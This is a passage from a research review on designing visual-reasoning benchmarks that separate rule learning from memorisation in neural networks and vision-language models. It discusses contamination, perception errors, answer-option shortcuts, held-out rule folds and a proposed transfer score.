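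The researchers then wrote 50 new tasks, on which the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. They estimate that these tasks are harder than ARC-AGI-1 but easier than its successor, ARC-AGI-2, so contamination alone can't explain the lower scores. Members of the research team had solved every task, but they kept a task even if only one of the two or three people who tried it got it right.

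Smaller networks whose training data is known show a similar drop from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. *LoopSight* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small vision transformers on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and on synthetic examples of them. After further training on the examples in each test task, the networks scored 67% to 70% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 13% to 16% on ARC-AGI-2. A large drop can therefore occur without any leak, because ARC-AGI-2 is much harder.

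### Unseen combinations in Compositional-ARC

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by teaching the rules in the prompt. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) does this with five types of grid transformation: moving, rotating, reflecting, extending and recolouring an object. The prompt shows examples of single transformations and simple combinations. The solver must then apply a more complex combination that the examples didn't include.

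A task's examples could show an object moving down, rotating or changing colour, separately and in pairs, while the test requires all three changes at once. This resembles PGM's held-out pairs.

The researcher knows which combinations the prompt contains, but not what was in the model's training data. A model that answers correctly may not have learned the individual transformations from the prompt, because rotation and reflection are common in other puzzles. A wrong answer is easier to interpret if the model can perform each transformation separately.

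### Matrix puzzles and other tests with images

Text versions of the puzzles don't test perception, which is still a weakness of general-purpose models. In the StemBind test by He and colleagues, 22 of the 24 models did better at naming a puzzle's rule than at choosing its answer. The researchers interpret this as difficulty connecting a rule to a particular case.

This gap depends heavily on the type of puzzle. On the five types that involve finding a rule, GPT-5.4 named the rule 50% of the time and chose the right answer 36% of the time, on average. On paper-folding puzzles, the figures were 90.0% and 28.6%. That larger gap is weak evidence about abstract rules, because recognising that a puzzle is about folding paper is much easier than working out where the holes will be. The much smaller gap on the rule-finding puzzles is more relevant to Raven-style matrices.

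Longer reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4 solve the puzzles. With thinking mode on, its accuracy rose by 2.4 points on questions about what a puzzle shows, but fell by 1.8 points on questions about the rules and 4.6 points on final answers.

*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on eight kinds of visual puzzle, including analogies, mental rotation and paper folding. People averaged 80%, while the best models, from the generation of GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below 50%. Each wrong answer reflects a particular mistake, such as confusing a reflection with a rotation, so the option a model picks can indicate where it went wrong.

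People did worse on the harder puzzles, but the models' accuracy stayed about the same at every difficulty level. Sinha and colleagues take this to mean that the models lack the basic operations needed for these tasks. But a model's accuracy could also be unrelated to difficulty if it misreads the images or often guesses.

Newer models still make many perceptual errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text.

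The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently within a family. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right 88.5% of the time. This is close to the observed figure, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that small changes confuse the models.

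Other recent tests also found weaknesses in perception:

- *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 17 visual tasks, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%.
- *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures on intuitive visual questions, such as whether an object would fit somewhere. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring things the image didn't show directly and 5% to abstract reasoning.
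- *HumanSightBench* (2026) compared models on 21 visual abilities. GPT-6-Astra ranked first or joint first in 14 of them, but another model did better at perceiving colour.

None of these three tests requires a solver to find a rule and apply it to a new attribute, so the 5% doesn't mean that abstract rules are easy for models. Beger and colleagues gave models the same ConceptARC puzzles as text and as images, which helps to separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning.

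### Training vision-language models on puzzles

Researchers can recover some control over the training data by giving a general-purpose model extra training on puzzles. They commonly use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't prevent shortcuts, because a shortcut that gives the right answer earns the same reward as the intended rule.

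Sinha and colleagues tried both methods on an open model. They also provide 20,000 extra training puzzles built from the same templates and difficulty settings as the test, so an improvement after training on them would be in-distribution.

A researcher could also test transfer by training one copy of the model with each method on seven of the eight kinds of puzzle, then testing both copies and the original model on the eighth. The comparison would show whether either method had taught something that carries over to a new kind of puzzle. The original model's earlier exposure to paper folding or mental rotation would still be unknown, but it would be the same for all three models.

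Mondorf and colleagues' results suggest that a fair comparison also requires giving both methods the same number of examples. When they trained a small vision transformer from scratch on their new tasks, increasing the examples from 3 to 24 per task raised its accuracy on new grids from 17.6% to 77.4%. If one method used more examples, a gain like this could look like an advantage of the method itself.

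## How to design a test that separates rule learning from memorisation

A network that has memorised which rows are acceptable can score as well on familiar puzzles as one that has learned the rule. A test on withheld rules or attributes should distinguish the two, but small design details can make a network succeed or fail for some other reason. The table lists seven requirements for such a test.

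| Requirement | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Change one thing at a time | Blaming the rule for a drop that came from longer rows or new values |
| Make every test puzzle depend on the held-out element | Counting familiar puzzles as generalisation |
| Include a wrong answer that differs only in that element | Rewarding a solver that ignores it |
| Run baselines that use only part of the puzzle | Mistaking a shortcut or partial knowledge for rule learning |
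| Check perception of the test values separately | Treating poor vision as poor reasoning |
| Choose the model's settings without the test puzzles | Tuning the model to one particular shift |
| Repeat with other random seeds and other held-out elements | Relying on a lucky run or an easy rule |

### Changing one thing at a time

*COGITAO* (2025) describes a generator of grid puzzles with four separate shifts: more objects, larger grids, larger objects and more complex objects. Each shift keeps the other properties fixed, and a fifth test changes everything at once. If a model fails the fifth test, its scores on the other four help explain why. Results on I-RAVEN-X are harder to interpret because its rows get longer and its values get larger at the same time.

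The test should also vary appearance independently of the problem. In *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), some of the generator's settings control a puzzle's structure and others control only its appearance, so a researcher could redraw the same problem in a new style.

Two studies that test networks on unseen combinations of attribute values can differ greatly in difficulty, because the new combinations can be more or less similar to those in training. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 networks to read the attributes of objects in images, then tested them on new combinations of values. They varied how many values a test object shared with the most similar training object. For example, a small grey square might share two of its three values with some training object, or only one. Accuracy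 usually rose with the overlap, although the amount and variety of training data stayed the same.

A study should also report how many rules each attribute keeps in training. SCL did much better when an attribute had lost one rule than when it had kept only one, as in A-I-RAVEN.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) separates two properties of a split that usually change together: how many groups of equivalent combinations occur in both training and test, and how similarly the two sets cover the individual building blocks. The researchers increase the number of shared groups by swapping members between training and test, which keeps the test set the same size.

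### Making the held-out element matter

A test puzzle can contain a withheld rule without requiring it. In PGM's held-out triples regime, for example, familiar triples can appear beside a withheld one. *ClassicLogic* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games such as KenKen, is stricter. Its training puzzles need only a basic set of solving procedures, while its test puzzles require at least one new combination of those procedures.

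A matrix puzzle meets a similar condition if one wrong candidate is correct in everything except the held-out attribute, as I-RAVEN-Mesh guarantees for its lines. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) applies the same idea to Bongard problems, in which six images follow a rule, six break it, and the solver must find the rule. When the rule has two conditions, some of the images that break it satisfy one condition and violate the other, so neither condition alone separates the two groups. The generator also discards problems in which a simple count, such as the number of objects, would separate the groups.

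Near-miss answers can introduce shortcuts. *TACIT Benchmark* covers ten kinds of visual puzzle, including matrices with five candidate answers. Each wrong answer in the matrices changes only the shape, colour, rotation or number of objects, so a solver can find the right answer using the same majority vote that works on RAVEN. No wrong answer changes the size, so a solver can also ignore size without losing accuracy. I-RAVEN's attribute bisection tree avoids both problems when it varies every attribute.

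### Baselines that use only part of the puzzle

A context-blind model detects shortcuts in the candidates, but other shortcuts depend on part of the grid, so researchers should also test a solver that receives only the last row, one that ignores the held-out attribute, and one that copies a panel from the grid.

In the easy and medium matrices in TACIT, the value of a rule-governed attribute depends only on its column, so the missing panel has the same values as the two panels above it. If the other attributes stay constant, a solver could always be right by copying the panel directly above the gap. This would also work when the solver has to draw its answer.

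A researcher can calculate the score of a solver that ignores one attribute but handles everything else perfectly. A real network makes other mistakes too, so it is better to measure this baseline as well. For example, the researcher could redraw all the training and test puzzles with objects of the same size and train a second network of the same design on them. Any difference between the two networks' scores would then come from the use of size.

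### Checking perception

To check perception in a trained network, a researcher can freeze its image encoder and train a simple classifier on panels from the training puzzles to predict each attribute from the encoder's output. The researcher then runs the classifier on the test panels. If it identifies size correctly in 99% of them, poor perception is unlikely to explain a failure on size rules. A low score is less conclusive, because the encoder may represent size in a form that a simple classifier can't use.

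The check should cover combinations of values as well as single values. When Camposampiero and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to read I-RAVEN objects, it got all the attributes right on only 11.3% of new combinations. If a test accidentally includes combinations of size and colour that training left out, a network could fail for this reason alone.

For general-purpose models, a researcher can replace the perception stage. Wang and colleagues, who traced most failures on ARC-style puzzles to perception, had one model describe each image separately and another reason from the descriptions. The first model never received two images together, so its descriptions couldn't include hints about the rule that connected them. The table gives accuracy (%) on a set of puzzles about which objects activate a board.

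| Model that described the images | Model that reasoned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5 did the whole task) | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 82.5 |
| None (GPT-4o did the whole task) | GPT-4o | 93.0 |

Giving LLaVA better descriptions raised its accuracy by 48 points, so perception accounts for most of the difference between these two older models on these puzzles. Repeating this swap on matrices with a withheld attribute would show whether better vision also helps there.

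### Choosing settings without the test puzzles

If researchers use the out-of-distribution test instead of a validation set to choose a network's settings, they tune the network to the shift that is supposed to be new to it.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found this practice in most work on VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Its designers made the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test, so that answers common in training tended to be rare in the test, and vice versa. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignored the photograph and picked answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training for that type of question. It scored 83.3% on yes-or-no questions, compared with 72.8% for the best published method in their comparison. On held-back questions from the training distribution,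 it scored 55.4%.

They also showed how tuning can exploit the same pattern. They penalised a network for giving the right answer when it was shown the wrong photograph. Raising the penalty's weight from 5 to 12 increased overall test accuracy from 51.2% to 55.4%, but lowered accuracy on held-back training questions from 59.3% to 54.2%. A researcher who looked only at the test score would have chosen the higher weight.

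A-I-RAVEN has a similar weakness, because the held-out attribute in its primary regimes never follows the constant rule in the test. A network tuned on the test could learn to avoid candidates that repeat the previous panel's colour, which would improve its score even if it identified no rule.

The usual alternative is to choose settings on puzzles from the training distribution, as Barrett and colleagues did for PGM. This keeps test data out of the selection process but may favour a network that memorises well. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) describes a validation set that includes some items from the test distribution. Such a set favours models that generalise but reveals the nature of the shift. Camposampiero and colleagues tried selection measures designed to favour generalisation and found that they did no better than ordinary validation.

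A compromise is to withhold two separate sets of rule–attribute pairs from training, one for validation and one for the test. Tuning the network's settings on the validation pairs would then favour transfer in general, without favouring the particular pairs in the test.

### Twelve pairs in three folds

The choice of what to withhold can affect the result as much as the choice of network. SCL's error rate on SimplifiedRPM had an estimated standard deviation of about seven percentage points across Shang and colleagues' 15 sets of withheld pairs, based on the standard error they report. *Complexity Induction* (2026) uses only two sets of withheld combinations for images with three shapes and four colours. Each set contains one circle and one triangle, so the experiment never tests a new combination with a rectangle.

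A small test can avoid such gaps by withholding each rule–attribute pair once. Suppose the test applies RAVEN's four rules (constant, progression, arithmetic and distribute three) to three attributes (size, colour and number), with nine values per attribute. Each panel contains up to nine identical objects in random places. We can divide the 12 resulting pairs into three folds. The table shows which fold withholds each pair.

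| Rule | Size | Colour | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 |
| Progression | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 1 |
| Arithmetic | Fold 3 | Fold 1 | Fold 2 |
| Distribute three | Fold 3 | Fold 1 | Fold 2 |

In fold 2, for example, training leaves out four pairs of rule and attribute: constant on colour, progression on size, arithmetic on number, and distribute three on number. In every fold, training still includes each rule on two attributes and each attribute with two or three rules.

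The arithmetic and distribute-three rows match so that every attribute keeps either progression or arithmetic in training. Training on either rule gives the network a signal to learn the order of the attribute's values. NVSA may have failed on some withheld progressions because its training lacked this signal.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) uses a similar rotation for combinations of two visual properties. If each property has *n* values, the method pairs every value with exactly *k* values of the other property in training. The remaining *n*(*n* − *k*) combinations form the test set. All values appear equally often in training, so differences in exposure can't explain why one is harder than another.

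To test progression of size in fold 2, a generator could build each puzzle as follows:

1. Choose sizes that follow a progression, and give colour and number rules that they also follow in training.
2. Discard the puzzle if another rule fits the sizes in both complete rows. For example, if both rows have sizes 1, 2 and 3, they fit progression and arithmetic. A third row that starts with 4 and 5 could then end in 6 or 9.
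3. Choose one wrong value for each attribute, and offer all eight combinations of right and wrong values as candidates.
4. Check that every combination of size, colour and number in the puzzle also occurs in training.

The wrong size in step 3 should sometimes be one that a familiar rule would give. If the third row starts with sizes 2 and 3, the right answer has size 4, and a good wrong size is 5, which the arithmetic rule would give (2 + 3). If the wrong size were always smaller than 3, a solver could succeed by knowing only that sizes increase.

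As on I-RAVEN's Center layout, a solver that ignores size but gets everything else right scores 50%.

### The control model

A network may do badly on progression of size because it can't transfer the rule, or because progression of size is hard even for a network trained on it. A control model helps to distinguish these explanations. It has the same design, trains on the same number of puzzles and takes the same tests, but its training includes all 12 pairs.

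When the control and a network trained on one fold get the same number of puzzles, the control gets fewer examples of each pair. With 42,000 training puzzles and three rules per puzzle, the control has an average of 10,500 examples of each of its 12 pairs, while the network trained on one fold has an average of 15,750 of each of its eight. The control may therefore be slightly weaker on the familiar parts of the test. A second control trained on 63,000 puzzles would match the average number of examples per pair. If both controls score about the same, the difference in examples per pair doesn't matter.

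With five random seeds, the experiment needs 15 networks for the folds and five for the first kind of control. Nearly 200 arrangements of the pairs into folds leave every attribute with at least one rule in training, so a researcher with more computing power could repeat the experiment with a different arrangement.

### A transfer score

We can combine the test, control and baseline into one number:

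transfer score = (test accuracy − baseline) / (control accuracy − baseline)

The baseline is the accuracy of a solver that ignores the held-out attribute. A score of 0 means the network only matched this solver, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on the withheld pair. A negative score means training misled the network, as when MRNet learned to reject candidates that changed the shape along a row.

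We can illustrate the calculation with PoNG's results on A-I-RAVEN, using its 95.9% on ordinary I-RAVEN in place of the control. With a baseline of 50%, the transfer score for shape is (59.4 − 50) / (95.9 − 50) ≈ 0.20. The table also gives the scores for a baseline of 57%, our rough estimate for A-I-RAVEN across all seven layouts.

| Held out | Test accuracy | Transfer score, baseline 50% | Transfer score, baseline 57% |
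|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 59.4% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Colour | 80.3% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the 95.9% comes from different test puzzles and so is not a true control. The scores are correct only if the baseline is correct. With the higher baseline, most of the apparent transfer on shape disappears, while the score for colour changes little.

The transfer score is also less precise than it looks. PoNG's standard deviation of 6.9 points with shape held out corresponds to 0.15 in the score when the lower baseline is used. When the control barely beats the baseline, the denominator is so small that the score means almost nothing. Researchers should therefore report the three accuracies beside the score for each of the 12 pairs.

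### Shared rules and memorised rows

A high transfer score would show that a network can apply a rule to an attribute that was not paired with that rule in training, but it would not completely rule out memorisation. With nine values, progression by one allows only seven rows, from 1, 2, 3 to 7, 8, 9. A network could put size and colour on a common scale, memorise these seven rows from colour, and recognise them in size.

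A second test could withhold rows instead of pairs. For example, training could leave out 3, 4, 5 and 5, 6, 7 on every attribute but keep the other five progressions. All nine values would still appear in progressions, so new values couldn't explain a failure. A network that had only memorised acceptable rows would not have memorised the missing two.

This should be a separate experiment from the three folds. If a puzzle combined a withheld row with a withheld pair, a wrong answer would not show which one caused the error.

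### Generating the answer instead of choosing it

Researchers can test how much a model relies on the answer choices by also asking it to generate the answer. Each of TACIT's ten tasks has a version where the model chooses from five images and one where it draws the solution, which a program checks. For a maze, the program traces the path and tests whether it crosses a wall. For a matrix, it compares the drawing with the correct panel and requires a score of at least 0.997 on a standard similarity measure with a maximum of 1. The paper introduces the puzzles but doesn't test any models on them.

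Comparing scores across the two formats requires some care, because a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 60% with five choices and 50% when it has to draw. A model may also know the answer but draw it badly. In the three-fold design, a network could avoid this second problem by giving the missing panel's size, colour and number as three values instead of drawing the panel. A program could then check the held-out attribute separately from the other two.

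Other recent benchmarks also require complete solutions. *GenPuzzle* (2026) tests image generators on 2,005 problems, including mazes, tangrams and visual patterns. Some of its problems come from public sources, so models may have trained on them.

### Asking for the rule

Xu and colleagues tested models on their Bongard problems in three ways. The models chose the rule from a list, explained it in their own words, and wrote a program to draw new scenes that followed a given rule. The table gives results (%) for 24 withheld combinations of familiar conditions. The researchers trained UniLIP, a small open model, on their problems, while GPT-6-Sol had no such training.

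| Model | Chose the rule | Explained the rule | Drew scenes that fit a given rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 84.1 | 5.3 | 83.4 |
| UniLIP | 66.0 | 16.5 | 38.4 |

GPT-6-Sol could usually turn a stated rule into correct scenes, so it understood what the rules meant. It could also usually pick the correct rule from a list, but it rarely stated the rule unaided. A multiple-choice score can therefore greatly overestimate how often a model finds a rule for itself.

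The answer options may also hint at which one is correct. GPT-6-Sol chose correctly more often on withheld combinations than on the benchmark's familiar rules (68.8%), although it explained them less often. If the wrong options for a two-part rule are easier to eliminate, the higher score is weak evidence of generalisation. Giving a model only the options would test this.

The 5.3% figure also needs checking. A small language model marked the explanations, and its marks matched people's on 94% of a sample of 400. But most explanations in the study were wrong, so a model that rejected all of them could also have matched people's marks closely. It would be more informative to report how often the model accepted explanations that people had accepted.

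For a network trained only on matrices, the simplest method is to add an output that names the rule on each attribute. If size had its own output in fold 2, "progression" would never be the right label for it in training, so that output would probably learn not to give that label. Sharing one output across all three attributes avoids this, but it builds in some of the transfer that the test is meant to measure.

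Barrett and colleagues found that WReN chose the right answer more often when it was more certain about the rule labels it predicted. If a network is confident about the wrong rule on withheld pairs, it may be applying a familiar rule by mistake.

### Probing the network's vectors

A network may detect a rule internally and still choose the wrong candidate. To check for this, a researcher can train a simple classifier on the network's internal vectors to recognise progression of colour and number, then test whether the classifier also recognises progression of size. If it does, the network represents the rule similarly for all three attributes, although it might not use that information to choose its answer.

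Repeating the check at every layer can help locate the problem. Shang and colleagues measured how well each layer separated rows with withheld pairs. Matching rows by distance on the raw pixels gave 47.5% errors, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The separation between rules improved gradually from layer to layer in ResNet-50 and the vision transformer. In WReN, it stopped improving after the network summed its pairwise comparisons, so the later layers contributed little. In SCL, it improved sharply at one late layer.

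In the three-fold design, an early layer might separate progression of size from the other rules while a later layer does not. This result would be especially useful because it would show that the network had discarded information it needed.

### What remains ambiguous

Even a carefully designed generator can't remove every alternative explanation from a puzzle. Barrett and colleagues point out that a solver could in principle find a reason for any candidate answer, and that the right answer usually has the simplest justification. Step 2 of the worked example removes conflicts among the four chosen rules, but a person or network might find a fifth rule that the puzzle's designers never considered.

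Inspecting puzzles by hand helps to catch faulty ones. Xu and colleagues checked 1,000 of their 22,797 test problems and corrected 34 that had an ambiguous or invalid option. If the unchecked problems had faults at the same rate, about 740 more would be faulty. A generator should also check that its changes are visible. For example, TACIT rotates shapes in steps of 90 degrees, which leaves a square looking the same.

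People can help to identify unfair puzzles. If most people choose the same "wrong" answer, the puzzle probably has a second reasonable solution, whereas scattered answers may just mean that it is hard. People also made many errors on SimplifiedRPM, so failing such a test doesn't mean that a solver lacks abstract rules altogether. But human accuracy can't replace the control model, because researchers can't prevent people from seeing progression of size before the test.

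Success can also come from structure that the designers supplied, such as NVSA's built-in rules. Designers can supply structure for perception too. Camposampiero and colleagues increased accuracy on new combinations in I-RAVEN from 11.3% to 66.2% by giving each attribute its own first layer in the network, and to 76.1% by giving each attribute a separate network. Both gains depend on the researchers' decision about which attributes to separate.

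Researchers should therefore report a transfer score alongside a list of what the designers supplied, such as the attributes, the order of their values, the rules, or a rule detector shared between attributes. Where possible, they should also test a version without the shared part. The comparison is useful only if that version learns the familiar puzzles about as well as the original. SCL without shared weights fell to chance on ordinary I-RAVEN, so its results can't be used to measure how much the sharing contributed to transfer.
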